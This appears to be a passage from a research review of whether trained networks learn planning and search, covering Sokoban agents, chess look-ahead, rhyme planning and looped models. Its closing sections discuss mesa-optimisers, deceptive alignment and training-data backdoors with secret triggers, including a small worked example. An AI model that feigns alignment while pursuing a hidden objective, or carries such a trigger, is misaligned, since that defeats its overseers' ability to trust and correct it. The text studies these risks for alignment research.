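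*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) raised the same question for language models, and *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) investigated it in several versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. One of the second paper's measures uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to see what the model would predict at that point. Another uses the angles between internal vectors. The study found that the models underused their depth regardless of their size, their training or the demands of the task. It also says researchers still need better-validated measures of effective depth.

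A model that uses only part of its depth has less room for long chains of computation within one pass, but this doesn't rule out learned algorithms. A network that combines rearrangements in pairs can track a thousand of them in ten layers. This method can't shorten every long computation, and some have no known shortcut. Some models in the study were trained to imitate a reasoning model that writes out long chains of thought. Such models can get more sequential steps by writing more tokens, even if each pass uses only part of their depth.

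## Planning and repeated computation inside trained networks

The algorithms for modular addition and shuffled cups follow a fixed procedure to a single answer. Learned search requires the network to generate options, evaluate them and pick one. Finding a future move encoded in the activations doesn't establish that a network searches, even if changing that move changes its behaviour, because the network could recognise a familiar position and recall a whole sequence of moves without evaluating any others. Researchers have looked for something closer to search in networks that solve box puzzles, play chess and write rhymes.

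### Routes for pushing boxes

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, which here means using gradient descent to make rewarded actions more likely. The agent was model-free, meaning its designers gave it no explicit way to simulate the effects of its moves. Before each move, its network applies its three recurrent layers three times, and it carries its stored state over to the next move. After training, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels.

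To look for plans, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Each prediction used only that square's 32 activations. The probes did far better than similar probes given the board directly, so the probes weren't computing the moves themselves. The predicted pushes usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. Other probes predicted the agent's own steps in the same way.

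The researchers then tested whether the agent follows these plans. They designed levels where the agent normally took a short route but could also take a long one. They added the probes' directions to the activations to mark the short route as unused and point the agent or a box towards the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent then solved by the long route, for each layer they changed.

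| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the agent's planned steps | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Same, with random directions | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Change the planned pushes of a box | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Same, with random directions | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, the decoded plans became more accurate and the agent solved more of the difficult levels. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from waiting only once the probes could decode its plans well.

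*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a network with this architecture builds its plans. The network's stored state has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high number on a square means that the agent or a box will leave that square in a particular direction. Preventing the path channels from carrying information over from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 path channels chosen at random.

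The network's convolutional filters build a route in four steps:

1. Filters that read the board mark the first squares of possible routes, next to boxes and targets.
2. Other filters extend these routes, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour going straight over turning.
3. Obstacles put negative numbers into the path channels. The filters from step 2 carry these back along the route and erase it from the blocked end, so that another route can take over.
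4. Where two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Suppose two routes connect a box to a target, one 6 squares long and the other 10, and each route grows by one square at both ends in every pass. The short route is complete after three passes and the long one after five, so the short one can suppress the other first. This biases the network toward short routes even though it doesn't store their lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. When they also removed the filters through which two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

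This comes close to learned search, since the network generates several routes, prunes the blocked ones and selects one. Each filter applies only a simple heuristic, such as "keep going until something blocks the way", but the network finds its way through an unfamiliar level by repeating that step. Although the agent had trained on 10×10 boards, multiplying the route-extending filters by 1.4 let the same process solve a 40×40 level.

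However, the network's search is quite limited. It looks for routes on a grid that matches the layout of its own activations, and Taufeeque and colleagues found only parts of a model of the game's rules in it. When Bush and colleagues trained the same architecture on a small version of Pac-Man, they found little evidence that it represented the agent's movements the way the Sokoban network had. Probes found signs of plans covering the next 16 steps, but the researchers call these results very preliminary.

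Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their agent is a mesa-optimiser, which *Risks from Learned Optimization* defines as a trained network that is itself an optimiser. They point out that what it optimises differs slightly from the training reward. The agent loses 0.1 points of reward with each step, but the path channels don't represent this penalty, and the agent prefers short routes only because they connect sooner.

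The Sokoban agent is also evidence against fixed features. In the lazy regime, a recurrent network's random starting weights determine the operation it repeats. The agent's repeated operation reflects how boxes move and what blocks them, and the researchers found the same kinds of filters in four other independently trained networks. So training changed the repeated operation, although the designers supplied the loop.

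### Future moves in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each square of the board as a token and chooses a move in one pass, so it has no built-in loop.

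Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. Each has a single best line of play, in which the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. A simple probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same method on a network with random weights.

To test whether the network uses this information, they made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that weakened the original best move. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced the activations on one square with those from the altered position. In the layer where the effect was largest, doing this on the third move's destination square lowered the odds of the correct move by as much as a drop in its probability from 50% to 13% would. The most influential of the unrelated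 squares had a smaller average effect, equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

They also traced part of how the third move influences the first. One attention head often copies information from the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this single connection lowered the odds at least as much as a fall from 50% to 18% would. Cutting all 4,095 of the head's other connections at once had much less effect.

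A heuristic could explain some of this. A player who recognises a standard sacrifice may recall the sacrifice and the checkmate together, without working out either. A network that did so would encode the third move, and disturbing that encoding could change the first move. But another experiment suggests that the network works out what the third move would achieve. Some attention heads follow the legal moves of a particular piece, such as a knight. When the third move was a knight move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the knight heads from carrying information from the move's destination to any square except its starting square. Blocking the relevant heads reduced the odds by at least the same amount (50% to 18%) in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

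Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Disturbing the third move of one line often made the network favour the first move of the other, as we would expect if the later consequences of both lines affect the choice. Cruz also found traces of the seventh move, though probes predicted it poorly. He could not tell whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

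If the network compares lines, the comparison may be very simple. The output layer scores each move using only the activations on the squares where it starts and ends. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network reasons in parallel, which fits this design. The network could therefore evaluate each option separately and pick the one with the highest score. That would still count as learned search if look-ahead produces the scores, but the network wouldn't need to go back and revise a line as a conventional search program does.

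Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used the logit lens to see which move the network would choose after each layer. They found 8,648 chess puzzles that the network solved in an intermediate layer but got wrong in its final output. The earlier tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. In 68.3% of these puzzles, the network's final choice was a quiet move instead of the correct check or capture.

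Sandmann and colleagues attribute these errors to a learned bias toward safe play in the late layers. When they changed the activations there to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. So the same network contains both heuristics and look-ahead, and the heuristics sometimes override the look-ahead. Finding an algorithm inside a network therefore doesn't show that the algorithm determines the output.

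Leela's training makes it an unusual case. The network was trained to imitate move preferences produced by an explicit search program, which pushed it strongly towards reproducing the results of search. But the training data showed only how much the program had favoured each first move, not the lines it had examined. Training therefore had to find a way of looking ahead within 15 layers without examples to imitate.

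### Rhymes chosen in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it chooses the second line's rhyme before starting that line and writes towards it, rather than choosing the rhyme at the end. They found internal features for planned rhyme words at the line break. They then suppressed these features and injected others to test whether the features influenced the rhyme. However, *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) notes that Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in only about half of their poems.

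A probe alone is weak evidence of planning here. If the first line ends in "fright", the activations at the line break are likely to contain the sound "-ight" because the model has just read it. A probe can use that sound to predict that the next line will end in "night" or "light", even if the model has made no choice. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?* (2026), therefore distinguish places where a probe can decode the coming rhyme from places that control it. To test for control, they replaced the activations with those from a poem with a different rhyme and checked whether the new line followed that rhyme instead. They tested three families of open models at more than ten sizes. A probe could decode the rhyme at the line break in all three families, but only the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 relied on this information.

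*Planning or Improvisation?* also found no such control in smaller models. Across 8,640 generated lines, interventions at the line break changed the rhyme no more often than the background rate, but the same interventions did change it when applied just before the rhyming word. One possible explanation is that planning appears only above some model size between 2.6 billion weights and the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

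*What's the plan?* (2026) reaches a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Adding the average difference between the activations for two rhymes changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it in models of all sizes. The results may differ because of the methods. Adding a strong rhyme signal tests whether a model can use a plan it is given, while swapping in activations from another poem better tests whether it makes one by itself.

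A rhyme chosen early might also have no effect on the rest of the line. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* therefore sets a stricter standard, which requires the same internal representation to cause both the planned word and earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model that has planned to write "accountant" should write "an" before it rather than "a". Some models met this standard in simple cases like this one. On couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

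*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested directly whether models prepare for a rhyme they have chosen. The researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, and models with 8 to 14 billion weights switched to the new rhyme. But the new rhyme was about as easy to predict from the words written after this change as from the words the models would have written anyway. So the models could keep a chosen rhyme without choosing the earlier words in the line to lead up to it.

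A simple heuristic is enough to explain the results for most open models: store the sound that ended the previous line and use it when the current line is about to end. The evidence for anything beyond this heuristic is strongest in the larger models. Even there, these experiments test whether an early choice affects later words, not whether the model compares several possible lines.

Plans may also be unusually easy to find in rhyme. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) suggests that models have distinct features for groups of rhymes because poems are common in their training data. It found no similar groups of features in code or cooking, so the same method couldn't test for planning there.

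### Networks built to repeat their layers

In the Sokoban agent, the designers built in a loop, and training produced a useful operation for it to repeat. Researchers have applied the same idea to language models. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), by Jonas Geiping and colleagues, describes a recurrent-depth model, a looped transformer that reruns a block of layers before it writes each token. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) notes that rerunning layers, unlike a chain of thought, adds computation without adding text for the model to read. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) cites several later models of this kind, including looped language models by Zhu and colleagues.

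Geiping and colleagues report that running more loops greatly improved their model's performance on reasoning tasks, although they trained only one large model and call it a proof of concept. They also found that the model's state took more loops to settle on some texts than on others, and that different starting states led to the same result.

These findings show that the model uses its extra loops, but not what it computes in them. A process that settles on the same answer from any starting point can be an algorithm. For example, repeatedly replacing a number x with the average of x and 2/x approaches the square root of 2. Starting from 1 gives 1.5, 1.417 and 1.4142, while starting from 3 gives 1.833, 1.462 and 1.4150. But the loops could also make small corrections to an answer that the first pass had mostly determined. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to decode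 the state after each loop and change it, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent.

Experiments on much smaller networks show that both can happen. The Tiny Recursive Model has only 7 million weights and solves puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI. Each of these puzzles gives a few examples of one coloured grid changing into another, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. The model starts with a rough answer and an internal state. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that it updates the internal state several times using the question and the current answer, then uses that state to update the answer. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times. It scored 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 8% on the harder second version.

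The design of Tiny Recursive Models suggests that they improve their answers over many rounds of reasoning. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) tested this by stopping one trained model early. The model got 38.25% of answers right on the first attempt after one recursion step, 40.38% after two and 40.5% after four. Using more steps than in training made no difference. The paper concludes that the trained model behaves more like a single-pass network than like one that reasons in many steps.

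The loop may still have mattered during training, because the model learned to improve its answers over several steps. This could explain why other researchers give recurrence much of the credit. The Tiny Recursive Model is a simplified version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has two recurrent parts that work at different speeds. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that later analyses suggest the hierarchical model's gains may come largely from recurrence rather than from the hierarchy. Those analyses concern which design learns well, while the early-stopping experiment measures what one trained model gains from each additional step.

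The benefit also depends on the task. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) compared several recursive models with a network that had no recurrence. The recursive models did much better on Sudoku and mazes, but the network without recurrence was competitive on the first version of ARC-AGI, and every model scored below 12% on the second. Recursion may help most when one deduction leads to another, as when filling one Sudoku cell determines the next. In ARC-AGI, the harder part may be recognising the rule from a few examples, and applying it could then take only a few steps.

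Researchers are also changing how the loops run. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes models that stop when their state settles instead of after a fixed number of loops, and others that explore several possible sequences of states. It also mentions a study of whether the same computation would be better used on ordinary layers. This comparison matters because a looped network can do better than a shallow one simply by computing more, even if reusing weights has no special advantage.

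### Repetition without a built-in loop

All these recurrent models show that gradient descent can find a useful operation for a loop that somebody has provided, but not that it can create the loop. The same is true of a chain of thought, where training determines what the model writes at each step but the repetition comes from outside the model.

Testing whether training creates repetition by itself requires a network that must produce its answer in a single pass through layers with separate weights. Leela is such a network, and it learned to look ahead through training. This look-ahead need not involve a loop. The attention head that links the third move to the first also responds to similar patterns later in the line, for example between the fifth move and the third. This reuse comes from the transformer's architecture, which applies each head to all squares in parallel, rather than from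 a loop.

In an appendix, Bush and colleagues describe training a feedforward network with 24 residual blocks to play Sokoban. Probes for the planned pushes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's own steps up to about the sixteenth. In some levels, the decoded plan appeared to grow from boxes and targets and to change when a route was blocked, much as in their recurrent agent. Interventions could also change the agent's route, and worked very well in the first block. They call this evidence preliminary.

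The table shows where the repetition comes from in each case.

| System | What supplies the repetition | What training supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Sokoban agent | Recurrent layers | An operation that extends, prunes and selects routes |
| Recurrent-depth language models and small recursive models | A block of layers that runs several times | An operation that improves answers on some tasks |
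| Language model with a chain of thought | Written tokens that return as input | The content of each step |
| Leela's network | Nothing within one pass | Look-ahead, with no clear sign of a repeated operation |
| Feedforward Sokoban agent | Nothing within one pass | Plans that develop over several blocks, possibly by a repeated operation |

The feedforward Sokoban agent is therefore the best candidate for a loop that training created unaided, though any such loop would have to be unrolled. The probes show a plan developing from block to block, but different blocks could contribute in different ways. Comparing the filters in successive blocks could show whether they extend routes by the same rule, and running a middle block twice could show whether the routes grow further. If the blocks do share a rule, gradient descent would have found roughly the same operation several times in separate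 sets of weights, which is unlikely according to the argument against learned algorithms.

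## What this implies for learned search

The Sokoban agents came close to learned search on a small grid. AI safety researchers want to know whether training also produces search in more capable systems, because a network that searches must judge what it finds by a standard its programmers didn't write.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally for outputs, plans or strategies that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Training is an optimiser in this sense, and its base objective is the loss or reward. If the trained network is also an optimiser, it has its own mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to produce good performance in training.

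Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Seeking doors and seeking red things earn the same reward in these mazes. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that seeks red things would still navigate skilfully, but to the red objects instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues also describe deceptive alignment, in which a capable network with a different objective learns to behave as if it had the intended one. They wrote in 2019 that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, and that researchers understood very poorly the conditions that would produce them.

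### What a restriction on training would have to exclude

Whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. This distinction complicates any argument that starts from a restricted class of functions, because a search and a much simpler method can compute the same function.

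Suppose a system receives a number b between 0 and 20 and must find the x that minimises x² − bx. Several methods give the right answer to within 0.01:

| Method | Work for each b |
|---|---|
| Brute-force search | Try 1,001 values of x from 0 to 10 |
| Binary search on the slope | Halve the interval ten times |
| Calculus | Compute x = b/2 |
| Lookup table | Read off a stored answer |

The function x = b/2 is linear in a single fixed feature, b. A model with one weight can therefore replace the search, and a network that computes this function might be using any of the four methods.

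A restriction makes learned search less likely only if it applies to the computations inside the network. Lazy training is such a restriction, because the hidden units keep computing almost the same functions as at random initialisation. It would make learned search unlikely if the network stayed lazy throughout training (including pretraining), if its random starting features contained no search procedure that suits the task, and if nobody ran the trained model in a loop. Linear representations don't meet these conditions, and neither does a training process that is linear at each step but keeps updating the network's features.

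### If training only selects what is already there

Some people start from fixed features and reach the more alarming conclusion that any deceptive optimisers are among the functions training selects from at the start. The original lottery ticket hypothesis was that a large random network contains small subnetworks that can match the whole network's accuracy when trained alone. In *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, the "tickets" are instead the functions that the linearised network can compute (its tangent space), and training picks one that fits the data, more or less at random. The post describes this as selection rather than construction, and compares it to Solomonoff induction, where the candidates are all programs and so include any deceptive optimisers.

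Abram Demski develops this worry in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*:

1. Call the actual training process T.
2. A clever adversary could design another process, T′, that produces the same behaviour on T's data but harmful behaviour on certain other inputs. (Research on poisoning training data to plant such backdoors suggests that this is possible.)
3. If training only selects tickets, the ticket that T′ would select already exists when training on T begins.
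4. Training on T has no reason to reject this ticket, since it performs well on T's data.

Demski first thought of this argument as an objection to one form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, because the conclusion seemed silly, but he became less sure. If the argument works, it undermines plans to start with a random network, on the assumption that it is harmless, and keep it harmless during training.

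We can check the last two steps in a linear model with two features. Ordinary inputs have the feature values (1, 0), and inputs containing a secret trigger have (1, 1). T requires an output of 1 on ordinary inputs, and T′ also requires −1 on triggered ones. Training on T′ gives the weights (1, −2), which also fit T's data perfectly, so the harmful ticket exists. But the second weight has no effect on ordinary inputs, so training on T leaves it at its starting value. If it starts at zero, the output on triggered inputs is a harmless 1. If it is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the output is −1 or lower in 2.3% of cases.

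In this model, training on T selects neither for nor against the harmful ticket. The 2.3% chance of going wrong applies to all triggered inputs at once because they share a feature. If ten triggered inputs each had a separate second feature, the chance of all ten going wrong would be about 4 in 10¹⁷. Deception requires coordinated behaviour across many situations, so random selection is a realistic danger only if the network starts with a feature that coordinates it. *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* expresses doubt that a random network contains even a dog detector.

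A commenter on Demski's post raised two similar objections. Harmless tickets might outnumber the deceptive one, or T′ might turn a ticket that would have stayed harmless under T into a deceptive one, much as brainwashing could turn an ordinary person into a murderer. Demski thought the first objection might work if the mathematics worked out. He thought the second fitted the original hypothesis better than the tangent-space version, in which training can't change the tickets.

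In the comments on *Parsing Abram on Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, one participant calls the tangent-space version scarier because, if training picks at random among the tickets that score perfectly and deceptive ones outnumber aligned ones, we should expect deception. Another replies that even a rock "contains" deceptive agents if we view it as a giant mixture of computations. So we learn little from a ticket's existence unless we also know how likely training is to pick it.

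### The cost of searching

Vendrov argues that inner search wastes computation. For example, a network that evaluates 100 candidates can use at most 1% of its computation on each. The argument, also posted as *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, does not depend on fixed features. His example of a system that does well without search is AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft and, he thinks, very probably doesn't evaluate many options before acting.

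Vendrov is less sure about the network inside AlphaZero, a game-playing program, because it learns to imitate the results of an explicit search. Leela's network learned in the same way, and Sokoban levels resemble the randomised mazes that he already treated as an exception. The planning studies therefore show that his exceptions matter, but they don't refute him.

Much of the disagreement in the replies is about what counts as search. Vendrov uses the word for evaluating many candidates and returning the best, while John Wentworth uses it for a general procedure that takes any problem from a broad class and returns a good solution, however few candidates it considers. Wentworth points out that people solving hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies. Vendrov wouldn't call that very search-like, since a person may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities.

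Demski sees a continuum from brute-force search to lookup tables, with methods like binary search and calculus in between, and proposes not drawing a line anywhere on it. He argues that two systems equally effective at pursuing the wrong objective are equally concerning, whatever their internal algorithms. Richard Ngo objects that almost any competent policy qualifies under this broad definition. Demski responds by excluding systems that consider only the immediate task, in some sense he has yet to define.

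For the red-door problem, the most important question is whether the same mechanism would work in unfamiliar situations and for other objectives. The formula x = b/2 solves one family of problems, while binary search on the slope can minimise any smooth function with a single valley. Vendrov's argument about compute is strong against brute force but much weaker against an efficient general procedure, which may be just as dangerous.

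Making search efficient could make misalignment more likely. Demski notes that programmers often reward a robot for moving towards its destination as well as for arriving, because this speeds up learning. An inner search could likewise become more efficient by valuing useful intermediate results, and might otherwise take too much compute to be worthwhile. But each added value departs from the training objective, and the network could pursue it where it no longer helps.

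Vendrov suggests that a network trained end to end to act in the world may be safer than one that writes C programs. His reason is that the programs would reflect human programmers' preference for short, explicit searches with simple, brittle objectives.

### Deep learning as a search for programs

Furman's hypothesis that deep learning is a tractable form of program synthesis contradicts the fixed-feature view. He denies that kernel methods do program synthesis, because the practitioner chooses a narrow class of functions in advance. So if large networks were lazy throughout training, his hypothesis would be false.

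Furman defines a program as a solution composed of simple pieces that each operate on only a few inputs. Without this limit, one piece could be a lookup table for the whole task. For example, a single table for the parity of 30 bits needs more than a billion entries, but 29 XOR gates with four entries each can compute it with 116 entries in total. Any network's architecture already consists of simple operations. Furman claims that training finds a further program within that architecture, much as an engineer configures a general-purpose chip to act as a particular circuit.

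His direct evidence comes from networks that researchers have reverse-engineered. Besides the modular addition network, he describes InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied in 2020. One of its units detects dog heads by combining units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Another detects cars from wheels, windows and bodies in the right arrangement. The network reuses the same edge detectors for many of these objects.

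Furman's indirect evidence is less decisive. He cites a 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, in which the same kind of network generalised from real labels but could also memorise random ones. He explains this by saying that a short program exists only for the real labels. But a kernel machine can also do both. It can fit any labels if its kernel distinguishes the training inputs, and the kernels of Arora and colleagues classified up to 77% of new photographs correctly.

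Furman also argues from parameter counts. To approximate arbitrary smooth functions of d inputs with error ε, a broad class of methods needs on the order of ε^(−d/r) parameters, where r measures smoothness. With ten inputs, r = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is ten billion. Networks handle images with far more inputs, so real tasks must have some special structure, which Furman thinks is composition. He supports this with theorems about functions that deep networks can compute compactly and shallow ones can't, but concedes that the structure could be something else. For example, the polynomials that Damian and colleagues studied are easier to learn because they depend on only a few directions in the input.

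He concedes two larger gaps:

- **How networks represent programs.** A program is discrete, while weights vary continuously. If we gradually change one network's weights into another's, and only the first has a certain subroutine, there is no obvious point at which the subroutine disappears. The input-output function can't settle which program a network contains either, because a lookup table and the trigonometric algorithm can give identical answers. Furman thinks dead units are a clue, since a network with units that never fire behaves like a smaller network.
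- **How training finds programs.** Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute, and even approximate versions take exponential time. Furman doesn't know how gradient descent could do something similar efficiently, using only local information. He speculates that programs with shared structure lie close together in weight space, with simple ones on the way to more complex ones.

Staircase functions fit this speculation well, because gradient descent learns each product from an earlier one. But parity of many bits is a counterexample to any claim that training finds whatever short program explains the data. A very short program can compute parity, yet parity is hard to learn with gradient descent from final answers alone. At best, training finds short programs that it can reach through useful intermediate steps.

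A commenter with a PhD from a program synthesis lab first took Furman's thesis to be that programs are fancy curves, and objected to his use of the term "program synthesis". Furman had contrasted deep learning with brute-force enumeration, but enumeration is a standard method of program synthesis. After rereading the post with "program synthesis" replaced by "Solomonoff induction", the commenter found it much clearer and asked who would disagree. The commenter expects networks to resemble biological systems, which are modular in many ways but fragile and full of odd connections. They also expect networks to find fairly simple solutions, but not the simplest.

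Furman admits that researchers have very rarely found clean algorithms in trained networks. He compares them to neuroscientists who study a chip running Atari games by measuring and disabling individual transistors, and who would fail to find the program it runs. Researchers' methods could likewise miss an algorithm in a network, which is a good reason not to treat messy results as a refutation but also makes the hypothesis hard to test.

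### Whether training prefers short programs

Singular learning theory may help with both of Furman's gaps. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet explains that the theory deals with directions in which a network's weights can change without changing its behaviour. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, for example, its incoming weights can take any value. Functions with more freedom of this kind occupy more of the weight space.

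In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius Bushnaq connects this freedom to program length. Suppose all programs are 100 bits long, and one hypothesis needs 20 bits while another needs 30. The remaining bits can take any value, so 2⁸⁰ programs implement the first hypothesis and 2⁷⁰ implement the second. A random program is 1,024 times as likely to implement the shorter one. Bushnaq suggests that something similar happens in networks if they can roughly imitate a general-purpose computer with limited resources.

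If he is right, this supports the original argument for mesa-optimisers, because a search with a simple objective is often a short program. A commenter on Vendrov's post made a similar argument about volume. Vendrov replied with the counterexample of a single-matrix network. Each matrix computes a different function, so the network has no spare weights to favour simpler functions. The preference for short programs therefore depends on the architecture.

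A footnote in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* also objects that a short program can run for a long time and so need a large circuit. A search step with 1,000 weights that runs 50 times takes 50,000 weights in a feedforward network but only 1,000 in a looped one. A preference for small circuits would therefore work against search much more in feedforward networks than in looped ones.

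*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives a bound on the prediction errors of a network that learns by Bayesian inference. The usual bound from singular learning theory applies only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, but this one also holds when the distribution changes, as in the maze with blue doors. It may not apply to gradient descent, which follows a single path through the possible weights, whereas Bayesian learning considers all of them and favours those that fit the data. The comparable guarantee for Solomonoff induction limits the total error over a sequence, so it doesn't rule out a mistake at the first blue door.

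Weight decay could provide a more direct link to gradient descent. Vendrov believes that training favours functions with a low norm rather than those with short descriptions. Tiberiu Musat has since announced a proof that the minimum weight norm matches the minimum program length. If the result applies to ordinary networks, favouring low norms may largely amount to favouring short programs. But the proof doesn't show that training reaches the minimum norm, and Abudy and colleagues found that standard weight penalties pushed networks away from perfect symbolic solutions.

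In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, its author doubts that we can learn much from the theory about the fine details of inductive bias. Understanding learned search requires those details, because we would need to know which of several short programs training is most likely to produce.

### Harm without search, and programs without goals

Even a sum of fixed features can reproduce the red-door problem. Suppose a linear model scores objects in a maze using two features, "is a door", which equals 1 when present, and "is red", which equals 2 when present. During training both are always present together, and the correct score is 1. Gradient descent from zero gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.4. In the new maze, a blue door scores 0.2 and a red object that isn't a door scores 0.8, so an agent that goes to the highest-scoring object will go to the red object instead of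 the door.

This model doesn't search, and its training was completely lazy. But if engineers add an ordinary planning program that looks for routes to high-scoring objects, the combined system becomes good at finding the wrong thing. Excluding learned search from the network would not prevent this, because training supplied only the objective.

Generated text can have a similar effect. A language model can write down several options, comment on each and choose one. Each step may be simple enough for a fixed-feature model, but the whole process meets the definition of search.

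A system may also pursue something consistently without representing it in one place. A commenter on *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* suggests that many interlocking heuristics could implement almost the same logic as a single central value. A value implemented this way might generalise less easily, but it would be harder to find by looking for an explicit objective.

Conversely, a network that has learned a program need not search or have goals. The modular addition network follows a fixed procedure, and InceptionV1 combines parts into objects, but neither compares possible plans. So even if Furman is right about deep learning in general, mesa-optimisers may still be rare. A commenter on Vendrov's post expects that most short programs producing a given behaviour are not coherent optimisers.

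A system can also search without having a broad goal. Taufeeque and colleagues call a Sokoban agent a mesa-optimiser, but it only plans routes on a grid. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.
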